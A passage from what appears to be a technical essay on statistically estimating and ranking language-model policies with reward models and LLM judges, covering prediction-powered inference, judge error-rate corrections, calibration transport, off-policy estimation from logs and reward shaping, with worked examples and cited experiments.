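The weight also rescales the reward model's scores, so they don't have to be on the raters' scale. The free constant for each prompt is a bigger problem, because it adds variation to the scores that is unrelated to quality. Comparing two policies on the same prompts removes the constant. The developer has people rate both policies' answers to each labelled prompt, then applies PPI to the differences in score and rating. The correlation that matters is then the one within prompts, which is often lower. For GPT-5's scores, Landesberg found a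 correlation of 0.47 over all answers and 0.27 within prompts, which correspond to factors of about 1.28 and 1.08.

With more than two policies, the best weights can differ from one pair to the next. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that the resulting comparisons may not form a consistent ranking. For example, A could beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Using one weight per policy avoids this but makes the comparisons somewhat less precise.

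On wins and losses, PPI needs far fewer labels than the error-rate correction if people label a random sample of the comparisons being evaluated. When evaluator verdicts are unlimited, PPI needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as counting human votes, and the error-rate correction needs (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times as many. In the example with p = 0.55, ρ is about 0.32. Counting votes needs 400 labels to make A's lead two standard errors wide, PPI needs about 360, and the error-rate correction needs about 3,500. The error-rate correction needs so many because it uses the votes only to estimate the evaluator's accuracy and doesn't use them as direct evidence of A's win rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in general and derives the conditions under which PPI-style estimates have strictly lower variance.

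### Savings with actual reward models

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured how many human votes reward models save when estimating the win rate of one language model against another. They converted the difference between two reward scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, which eliminates the free constant, and used it in the weighted formula above. For every pair of models with at least 100 votes, they calculated ρ², the share of votes saved. These are the averages:

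| Evaluator | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

The fine-tuned reward models were trained on votes from the same benchmark, excluding any that involved the model under evaluation. Fine-tuning may therefore be worthwhile for a developer who expects to evaluate many new models. Even in the best result in the table, however, each vote is only as informative as 1.33 ordinary votes.

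Zhou and colleagues checked the formula by repeating each evaluation 1,000 times on resampled votes, and the savings matched the predictions almost perfectly. A developer can therefore estimate ρ from a small pilot and decide whether the method is worthwhile. Without correction, both GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Skywork model gave clearly biased win rates, but their verdicts were useful once combined with human votes.

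Disagreement among people helps explain why the savings are so small. Suppose voters split 70 to 30 on every prompt, and each policy is the favorite on half of them. An evaluator that always identified the majority's favorite would have a correlation of only 0.4 with single votes, so it would reduce the number of votes needed by 16 percent. Collecting several votes per prompt would raise the correlation, but the extra votes would cancel the saving.

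### Corrected win rates on Chatbot Arena

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the error-rate correction on six older models from Chatbot Arena, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B. They treated the human votes as correct and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same comparisons. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10 percent of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and corrected its verdicts on the other 90 percent.

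The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which allow for uncertainty in both the win rate and the error rates, contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. GPT-4's true win rate was 85.0 percent and Claude-v1's was 78.6 percent, so intervals this wide often can't separate models that are adjacent in the ranking.

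The effect on the ranking itself depended on the judge:

| Judge | Votes used for correction | Exact ranking, uncorrected | Exact ranking, corrected | Kendall's tau, uncorrected | Kendall's tau, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% | 0.867 | 0.891 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% | 0.876 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% | 0.981 | 0.915 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% | 0.948 | 0.967 |

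Six models form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.867 means that Gemini put one pair in the wrong order in a typical trial. After correction, it averaged slightly fewer wrong pairs, about 0.8, and ranked all six models correctly in more than a third of trials. GPT-4.1's bias was already too small to matter much, and a correction based on few votes added more error than it removed. With four times as many votes, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too.

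The human votes alone might have done better still. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to be more precise than counting the same number of votes. For a policy that wins half its comparisons, the judge has to be at least 85.4 percent accurate on both the policy's wins and its losses. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the general version of this condition on Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate. Improving the judge isn't always enough to meet the condition, because disagreement among voters limits how often any judge can match their votes.

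The main argument for the error-rate correction is that it can work with labels from an older dataset. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and half of a policy's new answers are correct. The judge accepts 60 percent of them. If only a quarter of the older, labelled answers were correct, the judge accepted 45 percent of them, which is 20 points too many. PPI subtracts these 20 points from the new figure and gets 40 percent, which is too low. The error-rate correction gets 50 percent, because it takes only the two acceptance rates from the older data, and those haven't changed.

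The correction requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could alter these rates, and they suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers. The assumption is especially doubtful across policies, since evaluators are often harsher on one policy's good answers than on another's. The correction is safest when the same policy gets an easier or harder set of questions of the same kind.

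### Bounding the judge's errors

Small samples of human labels can produce implausible estimates of a judge's two error rates, so Shen and colleagues use the labels to restrict each error rate to a range that contains the true value with 75 percent probability. The range narrows as labels accumulate. Their method then finds the policy's failure rate and the error rates within these ranges that together make the observed labels and verdicts most likely.

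In tests on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe answers from the language model Alpaca-7B, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods including PPI. Dividing the answers into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30 percent. These gains are equivalent to having roughly 10 and 43 percent more labels, respectively, and were largest when labels were scarce.

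In return, the developer must accept some bias, which was negligible in these experiments but can be larger if the bounds exclude the true error rates. The method also requires pass-or-fail judgments, and the labelled and unlabelled answers must come from the same policy. The theory covers only the simpler case in which the developer fixes the error rates at single values. It doesn't cover using the same labels both to set the bounds and to estimate the failure rate.

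*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a policy's failure rate is below a fixed limit, which a ranking can't show. Suppose the limit is 25 percent, and the judge flags 90 percent of real failures and 5 percent of good answers. A policy exactly at the limit would have a reported failure rate of 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 26.25 percent. The method certifies a policy only if its reported rate is below this figure by a margin that allows for chance, including uncertainty in the judge's two rates. This keeps the probability of certifying a bad policy close to a chosen level, such as 5 percent, unless the labelled sample is extremely small.

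The test certified more good policies than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but fewer when it wasn't, and PPI usually did better than either. Feng and colleagues also ran a version of the test that used the judge's true error rates, and it did much better than every practical method. Most of the loss from using an imperfect judge therefore comes from having to estimate its error rates.

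Could a developer avoid this cost by estimating the judges' reliability from their verdicts alone? Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do so by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Here, s is a model's quality and γₖ measures how strongly judge k responds to differences in quality. A judge that chooses at random gets a γ near zero and has almost no influence on the ranking. With ten judges and 20 Chatbot Arena models, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally.

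This result is impressive given that it uses no human labels, but it depends on the judges making independent errors. If most of a panel favors long answers, the model will learn that long answers are better and will give the most weight to the judges that favor them most consistently. Such shared biases can't be detected from the verdicts alone, and Xu and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Why a weaker judge can't save more than half the labels

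Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any correction can save when the evaluated policy is at least as good as its judge. The theorem has four premises:

1. The true score of each answer is either 0 or 1, and so is the judge's verdict.
2. People label a random sample of the policy's own answers. The judge scores these and any number of further answers drawn in the same way.
3. The estimate has to be unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and it can use only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the prompts.
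4. The judge's verdict matches the true score on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the policy's answers are right.

The first three premises imply that no method is more precise than PPI with the best weight, so each label adds at most as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without verdicts. The fourth implies that ρ² is at most one half, which limits that number to two. The developer therefore can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts.

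The fourth premise is more restrictive than it looks. If a policy is right 90 percent of the time, a judge that approves everything is also right 90 percent of the time. A more useful judge with the same accuracy might catch all ten wrong answers in every hundred, but it would then also reject ten good answers, so half of its rejections would be mistakes. In this case ρ² is 0.44 and a label is worth 1.8. The value approaches 2 as the policy and the judge both become nearly perfect in this way. This limit also means the error-rate correction can't beat the human labels alone under these premises, because that would require ρ² above one half.

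The limit can be much lower. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and the newer one gets every question right that the older one does, plus some more. With the older model as judge, a label is worth at most 1.125. The uncorrected ranking is even worse, because a better model disagrees with the judge on every additional question it gets right. If several models are better than the judge in this way, its verdicts rank them in exactly the reverse order.

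Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, by replacing the answer key with another model's answers. They calculated the greatest possible value of a label from the correlation between the marks given by the two keys. This maximum stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert votes as the truth, it came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

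Two refinements helped a little. The first replaced a judge's single answer on MMLU with the probabilities it assigned to each option, which made each label worth slightly more than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a somewhat weaker model. The second treated MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. A label was worth more than two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, but in none when GPT-4 judged two stronger models.

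The theorem covers accuracy on questions with definite answers, pass rates on safety tests, and win rates against randomly chosen opponents. It also applies when the cheap judge is a crowdworker and the expensive labels come from experts. It doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as the bounded error rates, or methods that choose which answers people should label. It also doesn't cover a developer who assumes the judge's bias is the same for several policies and so can pool their labels.

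### Does the limit apply to preferences?

Preference comparisons can satisfy the first three premises, but often violate the fourth. In the running example, the evaluator agrees with people on 65.4 percent of comparisons and policy A wins 55 percent. The evaluator's figure is higher, so the fourth premise fails and the limit of two doesn't apply. The premise is more likely to hold for a policy that wins 85 percent of its comparisons. Comparing the two figures also makes less sense here than it does for exam questions, because a win rate depends on the opponents and doesn't measure skill at judging.

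The formula 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies, and it is usually the stricter limit for preferences. When two policies win equally often and the evaluator is equally accurate on both, a human label combined with the evaluator's scores is worth more than two labels alone only if the evaluator agrees with more than 85.4 percent of votes. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate of the reward models listed earlier for the Arena votes, agreed with 66.6 percent, which makes each label worth about 1.12 labels.

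Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of two to continuous scores, which reward models also produce, if the human judgment is still a yes or no. However, they prove it only for PPI, not for every unbiased method, and have to restate the fourth premise in terms of the probabilities the scores imply. The theorem does not cover ratings from 0 to 4, although the saving from PPI depends on the correlation in the same way.

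One objection is that judging an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, a program can check a proof it could never have found. Dorner and colleagues accept this and generalize their result to cover it. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the policy, a label is worth at most 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the policy's errors could in principle make each label worth 20. Their MMLU experiments don't test the objection, because the judge had to answer the same questions as the policy. MT-Bench is a better test because GPT-4 only had to compare two finished answers, and a label was still worth less than two.

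The objection is strongest where answers are objectively right or wrong and easy to check. For preferences, improving the judge helps only until it predicts the votes as accurately as possible. When voters split 70 to 30 and the policies are evenly matched, the saving is at most the 16 percent calculated above.

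## Carrying a calibration to a new policy, and estimating from logs

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on answers from the policy under evaluation. A developer who tests a new version every week would rather label one policy's answers once, learn how scores translate into human ratings, and apply that translation to every later policy. This works only if a given score corresponds to the same average human rating for each policy.

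### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face the same problem in drug trials, where they often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, because the outcome they care about, such as survival, takes years to observe. Sometimes a drug improves the surrogate and still harms patients, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are positively associated, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts.

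An evaluator's score is a surrogate for human judgment. Suppose the score can only be high or low, and people find each answer acceptable or not. Here are 100 answers from each of two policies:

| Policy | High-scoring answers | Acceptable among them | Low-scoring answers | Acceptable among them | Acceptable in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 40 (80%) | 50 | 20 (40%) | 60 |
| New | 80 | 44 (55%) | 20 | 7 (35%) | 51 |

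For both policies, people accept high-scoring answers more often than low-scoring ones. The new policy gets many more high scores, yet people accept fewer of its answers. Perhaps the new policy has learned a confident style that the evaluator scores highly. A developer who applied the old policy's rates to the new scores would expect 72 acceptable answers (0.80 × 80 + 0.40 × 20).

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Higher scores must go with better outcomes, the new policy must score at least as high as the old one across the whole range, and its answers must be at least as good as the old policy's at any given score. The example violates only the last condition, since high-scoring answers are acceptable 55 percent of the time instead of 80. The developer can't detect this violation without labels on the new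 policy's answers.

### The transport condition and its test

Write S for the evaluator's score, X for anything else the calibration uses, such as the length of the answer, and Y for the human label (the true reward r). A calibration f(S, X) predicts Y, and the developer fits it on labelled answers from the old policy. For a new policy π,

V(π) = E_π[f(S, X)] + E_π[Y − f(S, X)].

The developer can estimate the first term without any new labels. It equals the policy's value exactly when the second term is zero:

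E_π[Y − f(S, X)] = 0.

This is the transport condition in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). In the example, the second term is 0.51 − 0.72 = −0.21, so the calibration doesn't transport. This term is the negative of the policy bias that remains after calibration.

The condition concerns only an average, so a calibration can satisfy it while overrating confident answers and underrating cautious ones, as long as the errors cancel. Such a calibration may fail on a different mix of prompts. For ranking alone, it is enough that the average remaining error is the same for every policy.

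To test the condition, the developer has people label a random sample of the new policy's answers, computes Y − f(S, X) for each answer, and uses a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. If the policy fails the test, they advise fitting a new calibration on its labels or reporting no value for it.

How large a failure can such a sample miss? It depends on how widely the differences Y − f(S, X) vary. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, examined 480 labelled answers from the public part of Landesberg and Narayan's data. The labels had a standard deviation of 0.227 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.39 with the judge's scores. A straight-line calibration would therefore leave differences with a standard deviation of about 0.21. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the test then has these limits:

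| Labels from the new policy | Average error that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.059 |
| 200 | 0.041 |
| about 860 | 0.020 |

With 50 labels, the test misses an average error of 0.04 nearly three times out of four, and an error of that size is enough to reverse the order of two similar checkpoints. The table also does not include the uncertainty in f itself. A passed test is therefore good evidence against a gross failure but only weak evidence about small ones. *CJE*, the method's software package, now allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail.

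A developer who has these labels could also add their average difference from the predictions to the estimate, as in prediction-powered inference. With 50 labels, the result would have a standard error of about 0.03 and no bias. If the calibration passes the test, reusing it can give a narrower interval, but that interval doesn't account for any error the test missed. When comparing two policies that are close, I expect correcting the estimate to be a safer use of the labels than testing the calibration.

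### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested the approach on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with five policies answering each one. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, and a clone differed only in its random seed. The third was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth was the base model with a system prompt telling it to imagine parallel universes and pick the answer that most improves the user's life. The fifth had instructions to confuse and mislead. GPT-5 scored all of the roughly 25,000 answers, and the study treated those scores as ground truth. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which costs about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

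The calibration uses monotone regression, which finds the function that comes closest to the labels without ever falling as the score rises. Suppose answers scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The last two labels are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving calibrated values of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65. The calibrated values have the same overall average as the labels. A second version first combines the score with the answer's length, then applies monotone regression to the result.

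The experiment varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the share of labelled answers from 5 to 100 percent, with 50 random repetitions of each combination. These are the averages:

| Method | Policy pairs in the right order | Best policy identified | Typical error in a policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Monotone calibration | 91.8% | 84.1% | 0.022 |
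| Monotone calibration with length | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

With all the prompts and labels on only 5 percent of the base policy's answers, the version that included length put 99 percent of pairs in the correct order. Evaluating all five policies this way cost about $4, not counting labels for the transport test, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything.

Calibration improved the estimated values much more than the ranking. The 95 percent intervals around raw scores didn't contain the true value in any of 50 runs, because they allowed for chance but not for the judge's bias. Intervals that treated the fitted calibration as exact contained the true value only 15 to 52 percent of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to nearly 95 percent by refitting the calibration on 2,000 resampled datasets and correcting for its average error on the labelled answers.

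The transport test passed the clone, the larger model and the parallel-universe prompt. The unhelpful policy failed with an average difference of −0.31, which means that the calibrated scores overrated it by 0.31. It still ranked last, because even its inflated value, apparently about 0.48, was well below the others' 0.75 or so. (Landesberg and Narayan call 0.48 the corrected value, but an uncorrected value of 0.79 would have put this policy first.)

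Calibration itself may have caused much of this error. Monotone regression can't extrapolate, so an answer that scores lower than anything in the labelled data gets the lowest calibrated value. On 20 prompts that Sood compared, the judge's raw scores put the unhelpful policy 0.54 below the base policy, close to the true gap of 0.65. After calibration, the gap in the full experiment was only about 0.27.

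### How much the experiment proves

The 94 percent is less impressive given that there were only ten pairs of policies, and four of them included the unhelpful one. If every method ordered those four correctly, calibration with length got about 91 percent of the other six right, and raw scores got 85 percent. One of the six compares the base policy with its clone, so any difference between them is due to chance.

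In Sood's comparisons, the judge could tell little about similar policies from a single prompt. It gave both answers the same score on 12 of 14 prompts for the clone and on 9 of 15 for the parallel-universe policy. It agreed with GPT-5 in four of the remaining eight cases. Any ability to rank these policies therefore came from averaging over many prompts.

A more serious limitation is that a model supplied the reference labels. GPT-5 and the judge come from the same company and received the same scoring instructions, so they may share preferences that people don't have. If both overrate confident answers, the calibration reproduces the error and the transport test can't detect it. The *CJE* documentation states that the study is not a validation against human judgment. It also describes a check on medical answers graded by physicians, where labels on 5 percent of the data brought estimates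 within 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points of the full result. This check is encouraging, but it was a single retrospective run and didn't test the ranking of policies.

Landesberg and Narayan also ran a smaller experiment on programming problems, with unit tests as the ground truth and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The calibration, fitted on GPT-4o's answers, overestimated the pass rate of GPT-4o-mini's own programs by 6.5 percentage points. The true pass rates were 87.4 percent for GPT-4o and 80.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini, so the bias would have made the two models look equally good. A transport test with 50 labels would usually have failed to detect this bias.

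A calibration can also fail when the policies' answers differ only in how often they are good. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan fitted a calibration on comparisons where one side won 30 percent of the time and applied it where that side won about 51 percent, and the estimate was 0.14 too low. The error-rate correction was within 0.007 of the truth on average, although it was much less precise when the two win rates matched.

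### Three ways to estimate from a log

Without fresh answers from the new policy, a developer has to work from the old policy's log. Suppose a customer service system chooses between two prepared replies, one short and one long. The old policy π₀ sent the short reply 80 percent of the time. The new policy π would send it 40 percent of the time. The log has 100 entries:

| Reply | Times sent | Satisfied customers | Probability under π₀ | Probability under π |
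|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 40 (50%) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Long | 20 | 16 (80%) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If these satisfaction rates hold, the new policy will satisfy 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 68 percent of customers, compared with 56 percent for the old one.

The direct method predicts the outcome r̂ of every possible reply and averages the predictions with the new policy's probabilities:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y π(y | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, y).

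The estimate is only as accurate as the reward model's predictions. If the model correctly predicts 0.5 for the short reply but underestimates the long one at 0.6, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56, and the new policy looks no better than the old.

Importance weighting uses no reward model. It multiplies each recorded outcome rᵢ by the reply's density ratio, the same w as in the coverage bound:

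V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The short reply has a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the long one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimate is (40 × 0.5 + 16 × 3)/100 = 0.68, which is correct, but it depends heavily on the 20 long replies. If 14 of the customers who received them had been satisfied instead of 16, the estimate would have been 0.62.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights to correct the reward model's errors:

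V̂_DR = V̂_DM + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)).

In the example, the errors on the short reply average zero, so the correction comes entirely from the long reply. It adds 20 × 3 × (0.8 − 0.6)/100 = 0.12, which raises the estimate from 0.56 to 0.68. If the reward model had been right about both replies, the correction would have averaged zero even with wrong weights. The estimator is therefore unbiased if either the reward model or the weights are right.

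### Why the weights fail for long text

The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². In the example it is 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 entries are about as informative as 50 entries from the new policy. The effective sample size can be tiny for long answers because the density ratios become extreme. For Landesberg and Narayan's larger model, the weights spanned about 130 orders of magnitude.

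They tried to repair the weights by smoothing them with monotone regression on the judge's scores:

| Policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, smoothed | Coverage | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9× |
| Parallel-universe prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5× |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8× |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6× |

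After smoothing, the effective sample sizes looked excellent, but importance weighting ordered only 47 percent of policy pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. If a developer set every weight to 1, the effective sample size would be 100 percent, and the estimate for every new policy would be the old policy's average. Something close to this may have happened here. The typical error in the estimated values was only 0.025, as one would expect if the estimates stayed near the base policy's value and most of the other policies were about equally good.

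The coverage column shows the share of logged answers that are typical of the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan measure how improbable each answer is under the new policy, averaged over its tokens (words or parts of words). They count a logged answer as typical if it meets a threshold that 90 percent of the new policy's own answers meet. They advise against relying on logs when coverage is below 70 percent, and only the clone exceeded that.

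They also prove a lower limit on the standard error of importance weighting:

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) × (0.9/√coverage) × √(1 + χ²).

Here σ is the smallest amount by which outcomes vary for the same prompt and answer, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their probability among the typical answers. The table's last column gives the combined effect of the last two factors. An increase of 24 to 61 times means the developer would need roughly 570 to 3,700 times as many log entries for the same precision.

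Coverage explains little of this increase. For the larger model, it contributes a factor of only about 2.1 (0.9/√0.19), and χ² contributes the remaining factor of 11. For the parallel-universe prompt, coverage contributes a factor of 1.3 and χ² a factor of 47. An answer can be fairly typical of both policies and still be far more likely under one of them. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee reliable weights, though low coverage is a useful warning.

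Errors in the recorded probabilities made things worse. The clone was the same model as the base policy, so all its weights should have been 1, but its raw effective sample size was only 26 percent. To show that longer texts cause problems even without such errors, Landesberg and Narayan simulated texts with exactly known probabilities. For medium and large differences between policies, coverage fell from over 80 percent at 25 tokens to almost zero at 400, and the error of importance weighting grew 20 to 50 times. The error from scoring fresh answers stayed at about 0.01.

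The doubly robust estimator ordered 94.1 percent of pairs correctly, but it used fresh answers from each policy as well as the log. Calibrated scores on the fresh answers alone ordered 94.4 percent correctly, so adding the log did not improve the ordering. An earlier package page, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had described the doubly robust mode as the most accurate. The current package no longer includes log reweighting, which is still available in an old version.

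### Good rankings from logs of short lists

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, report that policies can be ranked well from logs. In their setting, a policy draws K answers from a list of candidates and ranks them, and a person then reorders them by preference. The policy's value is the probability that the person also ranks the policy's top answer first.

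Their main improvement is to weight sets of answers instead of ordered lists. This works because they assume that a person's favorite depends on which answers are shown, not on the order. If there are seven possible answers and all are shown, there are 5,040 possible orders but only one set. Both policies show that set with certainty, so every weight is 1, and the log shows the person's favorite regardless of which policy produced the log. In simulations with 3,000 log entries, a doubly robust estimator based on sets was always among the best at ranking five policies. The direct method was also among the best when its reward model had the right form.

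These results don't contradict Landesberg and Narayan's, because the simulated problem was much easier. Each prompt had only seven possible answers, so the log could cover them all. If the old policy gives each answer a probability of at least 5 percent, no answer's weight can exceed 20. The simulation also used exact probabilities, and Bhargava and colleagues created the new policies by randomly changing the old one.

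They also estimate a different value. When K is 2, a policy scores well if its first answer beats its second. A policy whose two answers are always equally good gets 0.5, whether both are excellent or both are bad. A ranking of policies that is accurate by this measure may therefore not match their ranking by answer quality.

Bhargava and colleagues did test language models, using 500 prompts with seven existing answers each. They treated Phi-3 as the old policy and evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. However, they rescaled the models' probabilities to cover only those seven answers, which removes the main difficulty of open-ended text. For this test, they reported only the errors in the estimated values, not how well the estimates ranked the mixtures.

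Estimating from logs is therefore most promising when a system chooses from a short list, such as a few prepared replies or the tools an assistant can call. Landesberg and Narayan likewise say weighting may still work for short outputs, choices between tools, and policies nearly identical to the old one.

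## Policies that act over many steps

The policies discussed so far act once per episode, writing a single answer to a prompt. A robot opening a drawer or a software agent booking a flight acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. An evaluator can therefore err many times in one episode, and small errors can add up.

### Reward, return and value

In a sequential task, a state s is the situation at one step, such as a camera image or the conversation so far. The policy chooses an action a, the state changes to s′, and the step earns a reward r(s, a, s′). The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

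G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy, V(π), is now its expected return from the starting states.

A value function gives the expected return from any state if a particular policy acts from there on. A critic is a learned estimate of a value function. In chess, the reward is 0 until the game ends, while a critic may output 0.9 twenty moves earlier because the position is nearly won. Adding up a critic's values over a game would therefore count the same expected win many times. A critic also depends on the policy. A grandmaster may win from a position where a beginner would lose, so a critic fitted to one player's games can be wrong about another's.

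### How errors add up

Suppose a reward model's error is at most ε at every step. The error in the return is then at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ),

which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. Reaching this limit takes errors that all point the same way. If they are independent with a standard deviation of ε, the error in one return has a standard deviation of only about 7ε, and averaging over many episodes removes most of that.

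An error of 100ε matters more when the true return is small. If every step can earn up to 1, the highest possible return is 100, and a per-step error of 0.02 shifts the return by at most 2 percent of that maximum. But many tasks give a reward only at the end. Suppose robot A finishes after 50 steps and earns 1, for a discounted return of 0.61, while robot B wanders forever and earns nothing. A reward model that wrongly adds 0.02 to every step before the finish gives A a return of 0.61 + 0.79 = 1.40 and B a return of 2.00, so it ranks B first. A constant per-step error cancels between two policies only if their episodes are equally long.

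Two policies that start from the same state can also reach different ones. If they choose differently at one step in a hundred, they will diverge at some point in 63 percent of 100-step episodes. From then on, the evaluator is scoring them on different states.

### Rewards that differ at every step but rank policies alike

A large per-step error can also be harmless. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and define a new reward:

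r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. In the return, γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on through the episode. If Φ is bounded, and zero once an episode has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy's actions.

For example, suppose a robot moves from A to B and then to a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9. Φ is 5 at A, 10 at B and 0 at the goal. A second robot takes the same route but first waits one step at A.

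| | True rewards | True return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct robot | 0, 1 | 0.90 | 4, −9 | −4.10 |
| Waiting robot | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 | −0.5, 4, −9 | −4.19 |

Every shaped reward is wrong, by as much as 10, but both policies' returns fall by 5, so the gap between them is still 0.09. In the previous example, an error of 0.02 was enough to reverse the ranking. The average per-step error is therefore a poor test of whether a reward model ranks policies correctly.

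The free constant for each prompt is the one-step case of shaping. When an episode consists of one answer, the shaped reward is r(x, y) − Φ(x), so the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt don't change.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A better measure would ignore shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes as

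C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random and independently. If we put the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in place of r, everything cancels, so a reward and its shaped version have the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Because a correlation ignores scale, doubling all the rewards makes no difference either.

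In the original experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in a maze that differed from the training maze. But EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates rewards on moves that can't happen, such as jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward model isn't trained on such moves and may score them inaccurately. The paper's measure, DARD, uses knowledge of how the environment works to keep to possible moves. *STARC* (2023) generalizes both measures into a family.

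All three need the true reward, so they are mostly useful in simulations where someone has written it down. A reward model that predicts human judgment usually has no explicit true reward to compare it with, so the distance can't be computed.

### A test with policies of known rank

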